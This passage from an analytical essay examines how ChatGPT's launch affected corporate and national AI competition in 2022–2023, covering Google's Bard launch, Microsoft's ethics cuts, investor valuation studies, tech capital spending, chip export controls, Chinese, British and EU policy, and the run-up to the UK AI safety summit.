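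In April 2023, the New York Times reported that two Google employees whose job was to review AI products had recommended against launching Bard because they thought it gave inaccurate and dangerous answers. Bloomberg reported the same month that Jen Gennai, who led the group, had overruled its risk assessment, and that staff who tried Bard had received scuba diving advice that could have killed someone. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

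On either account, the reviewers objected and Google went ahead. The claim that it did so because of ChatGPT is an inference, since senior managers might honestly have judged the risks smaller than the reviewers did. But by March 2023 Google was offering the public a chatbot built on LaMDA, a model it had held back the year before. Google improved the system over those months, but the company's competitive position changed far more, and this timing makes competition the most likely explanation.

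Google kept some limits on Bard. It labelled the chatbot an experiment and started with a small version of LaMDA, which also saved computing power. In April, The Decoder quoted Pichai as saying he did not want it "to be about who gets there first". In June, Google delayed Bard's launch in the European Union after the Irish data-protection regulator said the company had not given it enough information. The delay was a response to the law, so it is poor evidence of voluntary restraint.

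Microsoft's ethics and society team, which turned the company's principles on responsible AI into advice for product designers, had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft cut it to around seven in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. At the time, a vice president told staff that Nadella and the chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the team's last members. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's rules, and said that it had increased its overall spending on such work. Outsiders cannot tell how much checking Microsoft lost by closing the team.

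Microsoft also tested Bing with an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022, without prior approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The New York Times reported this in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it and said the board had later approved the work. This appears to be a clear case of a company skipping a check, but ChatGPT's release probably had nothing to do with it.

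The most direct written evidence of racing also comes from Microsoft, in an email that the New York Times reported in April 2023. The executive Sam Schillace wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product often wins in the long run simply because it started first. This reasoning exactly fits the definition of racing, though one executive's email is not company policy.

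OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months, even though an early release would have embarrassed Google even more. This is the main evidence of restraint in the race, but it is much weaker than the six months suggest, because OpenAI let Microsoft, its largest investor, go ahead sooner. Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4, so members of the public were using the model five weeks before OpenAI released it.

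### How investors valued the launch

Outsiders can measure the stock market's response more precisely than a company's caution. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, studied whether investors revised the value of companies whose employees do work that ChatGPT could speed up. A longer version by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) sets out the method:

1. The researchers took 19,265 work tasks from O*NET, an American database that covers 923 occupations. They used an OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to score each task. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on such a model, and 0 otherwise. About 14% of tasks scored 1 and another 22% scored 0.5.
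2. They averaged the task scores within each occupation. Telemarketers and proofreaders scored high, and stonemasons scored zero.
3. They averaged the occupation scores for each company, weighted by how many of its staff did each job, which they estimated from LinkedIn and other online profiles. If half of a company's staff had jobs that scored 0.6 and half had jobs that scored 0.1, the company's exposure would be 0.35. That happens to be the average for the 2,518 companies in the study.
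4. They sorted companies into five groups by exposure and compared the share returns of the top and bottom groups, giving larger companies more weight.

The researchers made the comparison using a portfolio called "Artificial Minus Human", which is "long" the most exposed companies and "short" the least exposed. An investor goes long by buying shares and goes short by borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If all shares rise by 2%, the gain on the long half cancels the loss on the short half, so the investor profits only if the most exposed companies do better than the least exposed. IBM was among the large companies with high exposure, and Starbucks, Walmart and Tesla were among those with low exposure.

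The portfolio gained an average of 0.45% a day between 30 November and 14 December 2022. Over 11 trading days that comes to about 5%, the figure in Eisfeldt and colleagues' current summary.

The two halves of the portfolio may not react equally to general market news, so the researchers also calculated abnormal returns. An abnormal return is the part of a share's movement that the movement of the whole market does not explain:

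abnormal return = share's return − (beta × market's return)

Beta measures how much a share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. The study estimated it from the previous six months. On 30 November 2022, for example, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by 3.1% and Microsoft rose by 6.2%, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Stocks rally after Fed chair signals slowdown in rate hikes* (2022). If we assume a beta of 1.2 for Microsoft, the market's rise accounts for 1.2 × 3.1%, or about 3.7%. The abnormal return is the remaining 2.5%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of these daily figures over the whole period.

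There is no good reason to credit ChatGPT with that 2.5%. OpenAI released the chatbot that day, and hardly any investors could have tried it before the market closed. But they had heard Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, say that afternoon that the central bank was slowing its interest-rate rises. Technology shares led the rally, probably because their value depends more on distant profits, which are worth more today when interest rates are low. An abnormal return excludes a share's usual response to the market but does not show what caused the rest. The same two weeks included a better-than-expected inflation report and a Federal Reserve meeting.

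Eisfeldt and colleagues ran several checks that make interest rates less likely to explain the whole result. The gain was 0.44% a day after adjusting for the market, and 0.35% after also adjusting for other features that tend to predict returns, such as company size and profitability. Excluding the technology sectors raised the second figure to 0.38%. Exposed companies also beat less exposed ones within the same industry, and the gains did not reverse over the next three months. ChatGPT probably caused a good part of the difference, though I would not put much weight on the exact 5%.

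Other economists have questioned how to interpret the study. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, a discussion of the study, Whelan (2025) asks whether investors expected higher profits or simply changed the rate at which they discounted future ones. He suggests testing the portfolio on more events, such as the release of a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, Dessaint (2025) is concerned that the exposure score may partly build in the study's conclusion that investors expected AI to replace workers, because a score based on saving time could pick out the tasks where AI is most likely to do so. Dessaint also notes that the estimates oddly imply that companies would lose value if AI helped only with their employees' secondary tasks.

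Even if the estimate is exactly right, it shows only that investors revised the relative values of companies. In a talk published by the Atlanta Fed (2026), a member of the research team describes it as a measure of how much financial markets think companies will benefit, and treats what companies do with AI as a separate question. Most of the companies in the study would use AI rather than develop it. IBM's shares could rise because investors expected lower wage costs, and that rise would not be evidence of whether Google had weakened a safety review.

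The first version of the study has more direct evidence that managers noticed. By March 2023, generative AI, which produces text or images, came up in 27% of large American companies' earnings calls, and in 13% of calls outside software-related industries. Executives were talking about AI much more often than before the launch. Companies that adopt a tool because investors keep asking about it are under competitive pressure, but they can adopt someone else's chatbot without releasing a dangerous one themselves.

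### The money from 2023 to 2026

Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 reported that global private investment in AI companies fell by about 7% in 2023, to $96 billion, while investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion. Investors that year mostly moved money from other kinds of AI to products like ChatGPT. The following year's index reported that total private investment in AI grew by 44.5% in 2024.

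On 24 May 2023 Nvidia, whose chips developers use to train and run large AI models, forecast revenue of $11 billion for its next quarter. Analysts had expected about $7 billion. Its shares rose by 24% the next day, and its revenue for the quarter came to $13.5 billion. The forecast showed that other companies were already ordering chips, so it is better evidence of a corporate response than share prices alone.

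Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft buy many of those chips. Their capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and equipment, has grown enormously. The table combines the tally of their results and forecasts in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) with the companies' accounts for the earlier years and a Financial Times count for 2025.

| Year | Combined capital spending | Basis |
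|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $150 billion | company accounts |
| 2023 | about $150 billion | company accounts |
| 2024 | about $250 billion | calculated from Fitzgerald |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | Financial Times count |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion | companies' forecasts in October 2026, from Fitzgerald |

These totals include warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and the sources treat leases slightly differently. Total spending was flat in 2023, but Amazon spent less on warehouses and Microsoft spent considerably more on data centres. Forecasts for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to about $725 billion after the first quarter. The upper end was $745 billion by July, then slipped in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity to Microsoft.

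Fitzgerald counts more than $210 billion in spending by the four companies in the third quarter of 2026, while Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives $207 billion. The difference seems to come mainly from Amazon's leases. Fitzgerald thinks spending of a trillion dollars in 2027 is likely.

Customers are paying for much of the new capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue rose by 103% over the year and that Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. But Google, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than they generated that quarter. Investors reacted badly, and the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value on 29 October, by Business Standard's count. Alphabet lost more than half of that, in its worst trading day ever.

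Part of the concern was search, where Google's revenue growth slowed to 12% from 17% the previous quarter. The company admitted that people were reading its AI summaries instead of using the usual pages of links. This threat to its search business had given Google a reason to hold back its chatbot in 2022, but waiting would not necessarily have avoided it, since users could have gone to ChatGPT instead.

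### How much of this began with ChatGPT?

The case for crediting the launch is strongest for Google. The company reorganised within weeks, its managers named ChatGPT as the reason, and it released a kind of product it had previously withheld. But the launch may have brought that release forward by less than Google's reaction suggests. Pichai said in October 2025 that the company's chatbot still had too many problems at the time, and that Google would probably have released it a few months later anyway. He was again defending his own record, but the LaMDA demonstrations in 2022 make the claim plausible. A later release might also have given Google's reviewers time to fix some of the problems they objected to.

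Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, its work on Bing and the first large cut to its ethics team all had their origins before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, in what Microsoft had learned privately about OpenAI's models. The release made the investment look clever and gave Microsoft an audience for Bing. Some venture capitalists had also invested in AI before the release. In October 2022, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and Jasper, which sold a writing tool, each raised more than $100 million.

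The launch of ChatGPT is linked much more loosely to the later capital spending. It showed that a mass market existed, and other developers, including several in China, soon built chatbots for it. But the four companies' combined spending did not rise in 2023, which suggests that the launch alone was not enough to cause the boom. Spending took off in 2024, after the companies had seen GPT-4, paying customers and one another's plans. Executives who set budgets for 2026 had three more years of evidence about what the technology could do and what people would pay for it.

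Rivalry still influenced those budgets. Pichai told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. An executive who thinks this way will keep building as long as competitors do, even if the return is uncertain. He gives up financial caution, and shareholders bear most of the cost if he is wrong. In October 2026, Google and Amazon, whose free cash flow was already negative, told investors they would spend considerably more in 2027.

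## National competition over AI in 2023

Governments competed over AI in 2023, in the same months that they began to discuss its risks together. Much of the competition was rhetoric, which takes little effort. Some governments also spent public money or restricted a rival's supplies, and these actions are better evidence of what they wanted. Several of the policies were under way before ChatGPT's release, so its influence on them varied a good deal.

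### The American argument against a pause

On 19 April 2023 a US Senate subcommittee met to discuss how the armed forces should use AI. Its chair, Joe Manchin, said that "the seeming overnight success" of systems like ChatGPT had "reinforced our instincts" about AI's importance, according to the transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2023). He wanted the Pentagon to adopt new technology faster than potential adversaries. Mike Rounds, the senior Republican, talked about winning "the race for global AI leadership". Manchin's wording suggests that ChatGPT strengthened a view the senators already held. They had supported the creation of NSCAI, the commission that had warned about China in 2021.

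The senators were also responding to an open letter that Elon Musk and many AI researchers had signed four weeks earlier, asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*, Rounds said that a pause could put the United States at a "six months to a year disadvantage", and doubted that anyone could enforce it on rivals. A six-month pause would leave the country that far behind only if China was already about level, and no Chinese company had yet opened a comparable chatbot to the general public. TechTarget reported that at the hearing Rounds called it a greater risk to pause "while our competitors leap ahead of us".

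The witnesses also opposed a pause, though for different reasons. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND and a former member of NSCAI, told the senators that a verifiable international pause would be "very difficult to broker", as quoted by Gizmodo. He was unsure how the United States would use the time. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces, feared that China would set the world's standards. He wanted the Pentagon to spend at least 5% of its budget on capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries", and his company would have benefited from that spending. Many officials were more cautious and worried about accidents and enemy interference, according to the Arms Control Association's *ChatGPT Sparks U.S. Debate Over Military Use of AI*.

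AI companies used the rivalry with China to argue for light regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses frequently invoked hostility between countries, and that several senators then repeated the connection between unfettered development and American values. The argument may have spread from companies to senators within those hearings, but Senators Manchin and Rounds had already used similar language a month before the first one.

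Politicians and executives also mentioned China when they asked for rules. In a June speech presenting his plan for AI legislation, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead". In July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senators that pausing American development would "hand over its power" to adversaries, as quoted by Abiri. But his main warning was about "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two to three years, and he asked for a system for testing and auditing more powerful models.

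### The chip controls of October 2023

The United States took its strongest action against a rival on 17 October 2023, when the Commerce Department tightened the export controls it had issued the year before. The 2022 rules had restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia had responded with the A800, a version of its A100 for the Chinese market that calculated just as quickly but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes how the agency closed this gap by dropping the data exchange test and restricting any chip that exceeded either of two limits.

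The first limit was on processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits (binary digits) in each value it works with. The threshold was 4,800. For the A800 the calculation is:

312 trillion operations × 16 bits = 4,992

The chip therefore exceeded the limit despite its slower connection. The second limit was on performance density, which is performance divided by chip area. Without it, a manufacturer could have split one restricted chip into several smaller ones that each stayed below the threshold. The agency also required licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, extended its controls to more chip-making tools, and restricted exports to two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries.

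The controls cost American companies money. Nvidia said in November 2023 that China and the other affected countries had recently supplied 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. The agency gave much the same military and surveillance reasons as in 2022, and did not mention ChatGPT or generative AI in its announcement. Officials already had a reason to revise the rules before ChatGPT came out, because Nvidia had made the A800 public three weeks earlier. But ChatGPT made the gap in the rules matter much more. By August 2023 four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia's chips, largely to build generative AI, according to the Financial Times.

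Abiri uses the Chinese developer DeepSeek's later success with Nvidia's H800 chips to argue that export controls do little to preserve a lead. But Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell it to China until Washington updated them, so the example mostly shows that the first version of the controls had loopholes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that Washington has repeatedly loosened the controls, and that countries have not yet adopted the level of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race.

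### China's response to ChatGPT

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but companies and programmers there used it through foreign accounts and proxy connections. Officials reacted quickly but not very consistently. On 13 February 2023, Beijing's city government promised to support leading companies that built rivals to ChatGPT. The state newspaper China Daily warned that the chatbot could help the US government spread disinformation. In March, the science minister, Wang Zhigang, praised OpenAI's work and compared the difficulty of matching it to that of playing football as well as Lionel Messi.

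The search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March, using recorded demonstrations. Its shares fell about 6% in Hong Kong that day. Baidu had been developing the Ernie models since 2019, so ChatGPT affected the timing and form of the product more than the underlying research. Alibaba followed in April, the speech-recognition company iFlytek in May and Tencent in September. By November Baidu's founder, Robin Li, was complaining that China had 238 large models and that building so many wasted a great deal of resources. Chinese companies were mainly competing with one another for customers and investment.

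At a regular meeting on the economy on 28 April, the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's leading body, called for China to pay attention to developing "general artificial intelligence", create an environment that encouraged innovation, and take precautions against risks. The Chinese term can mean either AI with many uses or AI that matches people across most tasks, so the statement does not establish that China had begun a national effort to build human-level AI.

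China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April, and the final version took effect on 15 August. According to Abiri, the regulator dropped a general requirement for advance approval and a demand for accuracy that developers could not realistically meet. The final rules also covered only services for the public, so companies could develop models and use them internally without approval. Public chatbots still had to pass security assessments and follow "core socialist values", and their providers had to register their algorithms. The government was trying to help the industry grow without losing control over what chatbots told people.

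Baidu could not open Ernie Bot to the general public until 31 August. Abiri, citing the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, attributes a delay of roughly six months to the security assessment. Baidu may have spent some of that time finishing the product, since it had not risked a live demonstration in March. Either way, American claims that Chinese developers faced no restraint were wrong. However, the delay affected public release, whereas the pause letter had asked developers to stop training larger models.

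China also restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and other electronics, by requiring licences from 1 August 2023. The restrictions were a response to the wider dispute over semiconductors, and there is little sign that ChatGPT caused them.

### New companies in China

The most detailed numbers on China's economic response come from *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether the launch of ChatGPT led people in China to start more companies. The paper divides the country into 166,156 hexagonal cells of about 5 square kilometres and uses 12.8 million registrations to count new companies in each cell every quarter from 2021 to 2024. It also identifies the 10,183 cells where someone filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, on the theory that people there would make better use of the new tools.

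The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in two groups. For example, if registrations rose from 20 to 28 a quarter in a cell with AI patents and from 10 to 13 in another cell in the same city, the estimated effect would be 8 − 3, or 5. Comparing cells within a city removes the effect of anything that affected the whole city equally, such as a new local subsidy.

The researchers estimated that each AI cell gained 5.038 additional companies per quarter. Across 10,183 cells and eight quarters, that comes to about 410,000 companies, or 6.0% of all those founded after the launch. Small companies accounted for the whole increase, while the number of new large ones fell. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers sorted the cells by patents unrelated to AI, which suggests that it did not simply reflect growth in inventive neighbourhoods.

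The 6% figure is less certain than the finding that AI cells gained more companies. Limiting the influence of extreme values reduced the estimate to 3.7 or 2.5 companies, depending on the method, and the lower figure would halve the national share. The calculation also assumes that ChatGPT had no effect in the other cells and did not just move companies between neighbourhoods. In addition, China abandoned most of its zero-Covid restrictions a week after the launch. Retail and business services had the largest increases, and catering rose too, a pattern that busy districts recovering from lockdowns could also have produced.

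In any case, the study is weak evidence of a national race. Companies closely connected with AI development or infrastructure accounted for only about 0.8 of the five. Most of the founders were starting businesses that might use AI, for example to write advertisements, and such use does not help China overtake OpenAI.

### Britain's "AI superpower" plans

The British government published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023. In the foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that leaving the European Union allowed Britain to choose rules that would make it "an AI superpower". Boris Johnson's government had used almost the same phrase in 2021, so the ambition predated ChatGPT. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, the white paper acknowledged that large language models might not fit a system built around particular uses of AI, but concluded that specific rules for them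 would be "premature" and might stifle innovation.

In April the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many purposes. The taskforce was to promote safe and reliable models and their wide use, and to "ensure sovereign capabilities", meaning that Britain should not depend entirely on foreign companies for an important technology. It was patterned on the government's Covid vaccine taskforce and was to invest in infrastructure and public procurement. Ministers turned it mainly towards safety only later that year.

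Britain backed this rhetoric with £100 million, and the focus on foundation models suggests ChatGPT's influence. Yet the sum was only about 1% of Microsoft's reported investment in OpenAI. The March budget had promised more, around £900 million, for a very powerful supercomputer and computing for AI research. The next government cancelled the supercomputer in August 2024 and revived it in 2025. Britain wanted to compete in 2023, but it was not spending enough to build a rival to GPT-4.

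### The dispute over the EU's AI Act

The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act when ChatGPT came out, and the chatbot made it much harder to postpone deciding how to regulate general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for developers of these models. Negotiators then discussed stricter duties for models that might pose "systemic risk", initially defined as those trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplications.

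A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, which gives:

6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

GPT-3 was therefore at about one-thirtieth of the threshold. According to Ritchie and colleagues, only a handful of models exceeded the threshold when negotiators proposed it.

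In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They feared that strict rules would hurt young European companies more than American ones, which could afford large legal departments. France hoped that Mistral, a Paris company founded that April, would compete with OpenAI, and Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

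The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that kept binding duties. Developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, give information to businesses that built on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models above the threshold would also have to test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Mistral's published models probably fell well below the threshold, so at first the heavier duties would have applied mainly to its American competitors.

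Emmanuel Macron, the French president, was still unhappy three days after the deal, warning that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. The following February, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the European Parliament complained that the campaign for a European champion had also served an American company. The governments' fear may still have been sincere, since Mistral needed money and computing power that Europe had trouble supplying.

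### Did talk of a race weaken regulation?

Abiri argues that countries are harming themselves with what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that they should abandon safety rules to win the AI race and deal with the consequences later. He rejects the three assumptions he thinks this bargain depends on: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers appreciably, and that the security a country gains by getting ahead outweighs the vulnerability created by rushed technology.

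His evidence is strongest on how long a lead lasts, because American companies lost much of their measured lead without any pause. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. MMLU scores were nearing the maximum, which shrinks gaps even if one developer remains ahead, but the Arena result is less affected by this problem.

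Abiri is less convincing about how much rules burden companies. He cites a British programme that helped financial companies test new products under supervision, but the companies that got into it may have been better than average. He also presents a survey of investors as evidence on AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets. His own example of Ernie Bot weakens his case, because if the assessment delayed Baidu by even part of six months, rules can slow a company appreciably. The question is then whether the protection is worth the delay.

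Events in 2023 partly support Abiri's claim about race language. Britain declined to regulate foundation models because it feared for its industry, but it had already preferred light rules before ChatGPT. China relaxed its draft rules, though the final version was still stricter than anything the United States required of chatbots. France and Germany weakened proposals for the AI Act but did not prevent new duties. The United States had almost no AI safety rules to give up, and Congress passed no major AI law that year. Fear of China may have contributed, but Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law. Talk of competitiveness mostly gave governments a reason to postpone or soften new rules, a smaller effect than the dismantling Abiri describes.

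Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, arguing that the story of a race between the United States and China "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". As quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says that the story is promoted mostly by Western voices, many of whom stand to benefit, and that the actual race is between American companies. Li's complaint about 238 models fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that China was not running a single national race. But Chinese officials used competitive language too. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN accused an unnamed developed country of pursuing "technological hegemony". American officials also seem to have believed what they said about China. The same paper quotes journalists who found that Biden's senior officials returned to the subject in every private conversation. Even if a rivalry starts with exaggerated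 fears, it can become real once one country restricts another's access to chips.

AI may help with intelligence gathering, cyberattacks and military planning, and if it also speeds up AI research, even a short lead could grow. A country that pauses alone risks falling behind without knowing whether its rivals have stopped. This is a strong argument against a unilateral pause, but a much weaker one against safety rules that let development continue. A government can also protect its lead by slowing a rival, as Washington tried to do with chip export controls, without removing any safeguards at home.

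Matheny combined the two approaches in his April testimony. He asked for strong chip controls to keep advanced AI from hostile countries. He also wanted companies to report large training runs to the government and called for research into testing models before release. He suggested requiring the reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry. On 30 October 2023 Biden used that law to require developers of the most powerful new models to report their training runs and safety tests.

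## From the pause letter to the summit invitation, March to October 2023

On 29 March 2023 the British government called specific rules for large language models premature. On 7 June it announced that it would host a world summit on AI safety. In the ten weeks between, some of the best-known AI researchers, and then the heads of the leading developers, told governments that the technology might be dangerous.

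### GPT-4 and the pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The company reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August, before it released ChatGPT, but to people who had only discovered chatbots that winter, AI seemed to have improved enormously in three and a half months.

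Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training. Its signatories complained that AI laboratories were "locked in an out-of-control race" and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused to pause. They also asked for new regulators, a certification system and rules on who pays when AI causes harm, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. The British signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the technology investor Ian Hogarth.

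No major developer paused. Musk, the most famous signatory, had registered his own AI company less than two weeks before the letter appeared. But the letter made competition between companies a public argument for government action, and politicians soon used it. In the House of Commons on 17 April, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter and argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe.

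On 31 March, Italy's data-protection authority announced an order that OpenAI stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages, and it cited a leak on 20 March that had exposed some users' payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding an age check, clearer information and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. The regulator obtained these changes under existing privacy law, but that law gave it no way to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

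### Warnings from inside the industry

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton, then 75, had done much of the research that modern AI depends on, and he said that part of him regretted his life's work. He had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He told the newspaper that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, but that Microsoft's new version of Bing had drawn Google into a competition that might be impossible to stop.

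Three days later, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. She told them they were responsible for making their products safe. The administration announced $140 million for seven research institutes and said that leading developers would let hackers test their models at a conference in August.

Altman went further than the administration when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, proposing independent audits and a government agency to license models above a certain level of capability. But eight days later, in London, he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was then being drafted. Two days after that, he said the company had no plans to leave. He may have sincerely wanted some regulation and still disliked Europe's version. Complying with a particular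 law might also have been expensive for OpenAI, unlike calling for regulation in general.

### The G7's Hiroshima process

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May. They told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI that would involve the OECD. The talks were to cover copyright, disinformation and transparency as well as safety. Heads of government had therefore started talks on the new AI systems, under Japan's chairmanship, before Sunak met the three chief executives.

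Through its Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 published 11 guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. In the code, the G7 asked developers to look for and reduce risks before and after releasing a model, to publish the model's limitations and to protect it from theft. The G7 created no body to examine models. China was not a G7 member, so it had no part in writing the code.

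Matt Clifford, an investor who became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, later acknowledged these other talks to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He mentioned the G7, the United Nations, the OECD and the G20, but argued that the British summit was the first international meeting of its kind because it focused on AI safety (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

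### The Downing Street meeting of 24 May

Sunak and the technology secretary, Chloe Smith, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May. The UK Government published a joint statement the same day, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The participants had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", voluntary measures that the companies were considering, and ways for countries to work together. Sunak still defended the white paper's "agile" approach. He also described Britain as well placed to lead an international discussion of safeguards, but the statement does not mention a summit.

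TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a livelier account, based on two people who knew about the meeting. After a polite conversation about Britain's economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks of AI. He asked why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. He invited them to the summit and persuaded each of them to let the government examine new models before release.

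The question about the declaration cannot have been about a published document. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the statement that TIME describes on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The government's announcement of 7 June confirms this order by dating the experts' warning to "last week". The pause letter was already public, but none of the three men had signed it.

The Center published its statement after the meeting, so the publication did not prompt the conversation. The Center collected signatures beforehand, so the executives might already have signed by 24 May and Sunak might have heard about the statement privately. More likely, TIME's sources, recalling the events more than a year later, conflated the meeting with the statement that followed. TIME may still be right that Sunak asked about catastrophic risk, because the joint statement from the day of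 the meeting includes the phrase "existential threats".

### Who proposed the summit?

Sunak gave his own account in 2026 in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of *Tools and Weapons*, a podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He recalled the three executives telling him that the technology was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to prepare for its risks. He said he thought about this overnight and told his staff the next day that world leaders needed a meeting devoted to AI. The timing is plausible, since The Independent reported that the executives had visited in the evening.

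According to TIME, Sunak invited the executives to a summit during the meeting, which would mean that he had already planned one. But Ritchie and colleagues, drawing on Politico, write that the executives argued that Britain could lead one. A House of Lords committee had recommended a London summit in 2018, so neither Sunak nor the executives had invented the idea.

The executives probably encouraged the idea, and Sunak decided to act on it. That week, on 22 May, OpenAI's leaders had published an essay suggesting that the most powerful AI might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Sunak has an obvious reason to emphasise his own decision, and by 2026 he was an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. He also wrongly remembered that the three men had previously appeared together before Congress. Still, only a government could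 call the summit and invite other governments, and British officials had to organise it. Sunak said that some of them doubted they could do so in six months.

### The extinction statement

The single-sentence statement of 30 May began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI. Unlike the pause letter, it contained no request that anyone stop or slow down, which helps explain why executives who had not signed the letter could sign the statement. For the same reason, their signatures are little evidence of what they would give up for safety.

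The AI researcher Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who had taught Altman at Stanford, suspected a commercial motive. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that many large companies "would find it convenient" not to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. A licensing system might make these models difficult to publish. Ng's explanation fits companies that had expensive models to protect much better than it fits Hinton, who had just left Google, or Bengio, who was an academic. Ng also invested in AI businesses, so he had his own reason to oppose strict rules.

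Even if the executives were partly self-interested, their warnings were unusual evidence for a politician. Companies usually play down the dangers of their products, but these executives said they were worried, and they knew more about the next models than outside critics did. Sunak had few people in government with the technical expertise to check whether they were right.

### Sunak's announcement

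The UK government announced the summit eight days after the extinction statement, in a press release titled *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. The release opens with the speed of AI development and then cites the experts' warning. It also mentions the G7 meeting and Sunak's conversation with the three executives. City A.M.'s *Sunak in DC* put the developers' "nuclear war" comparison in its headline.

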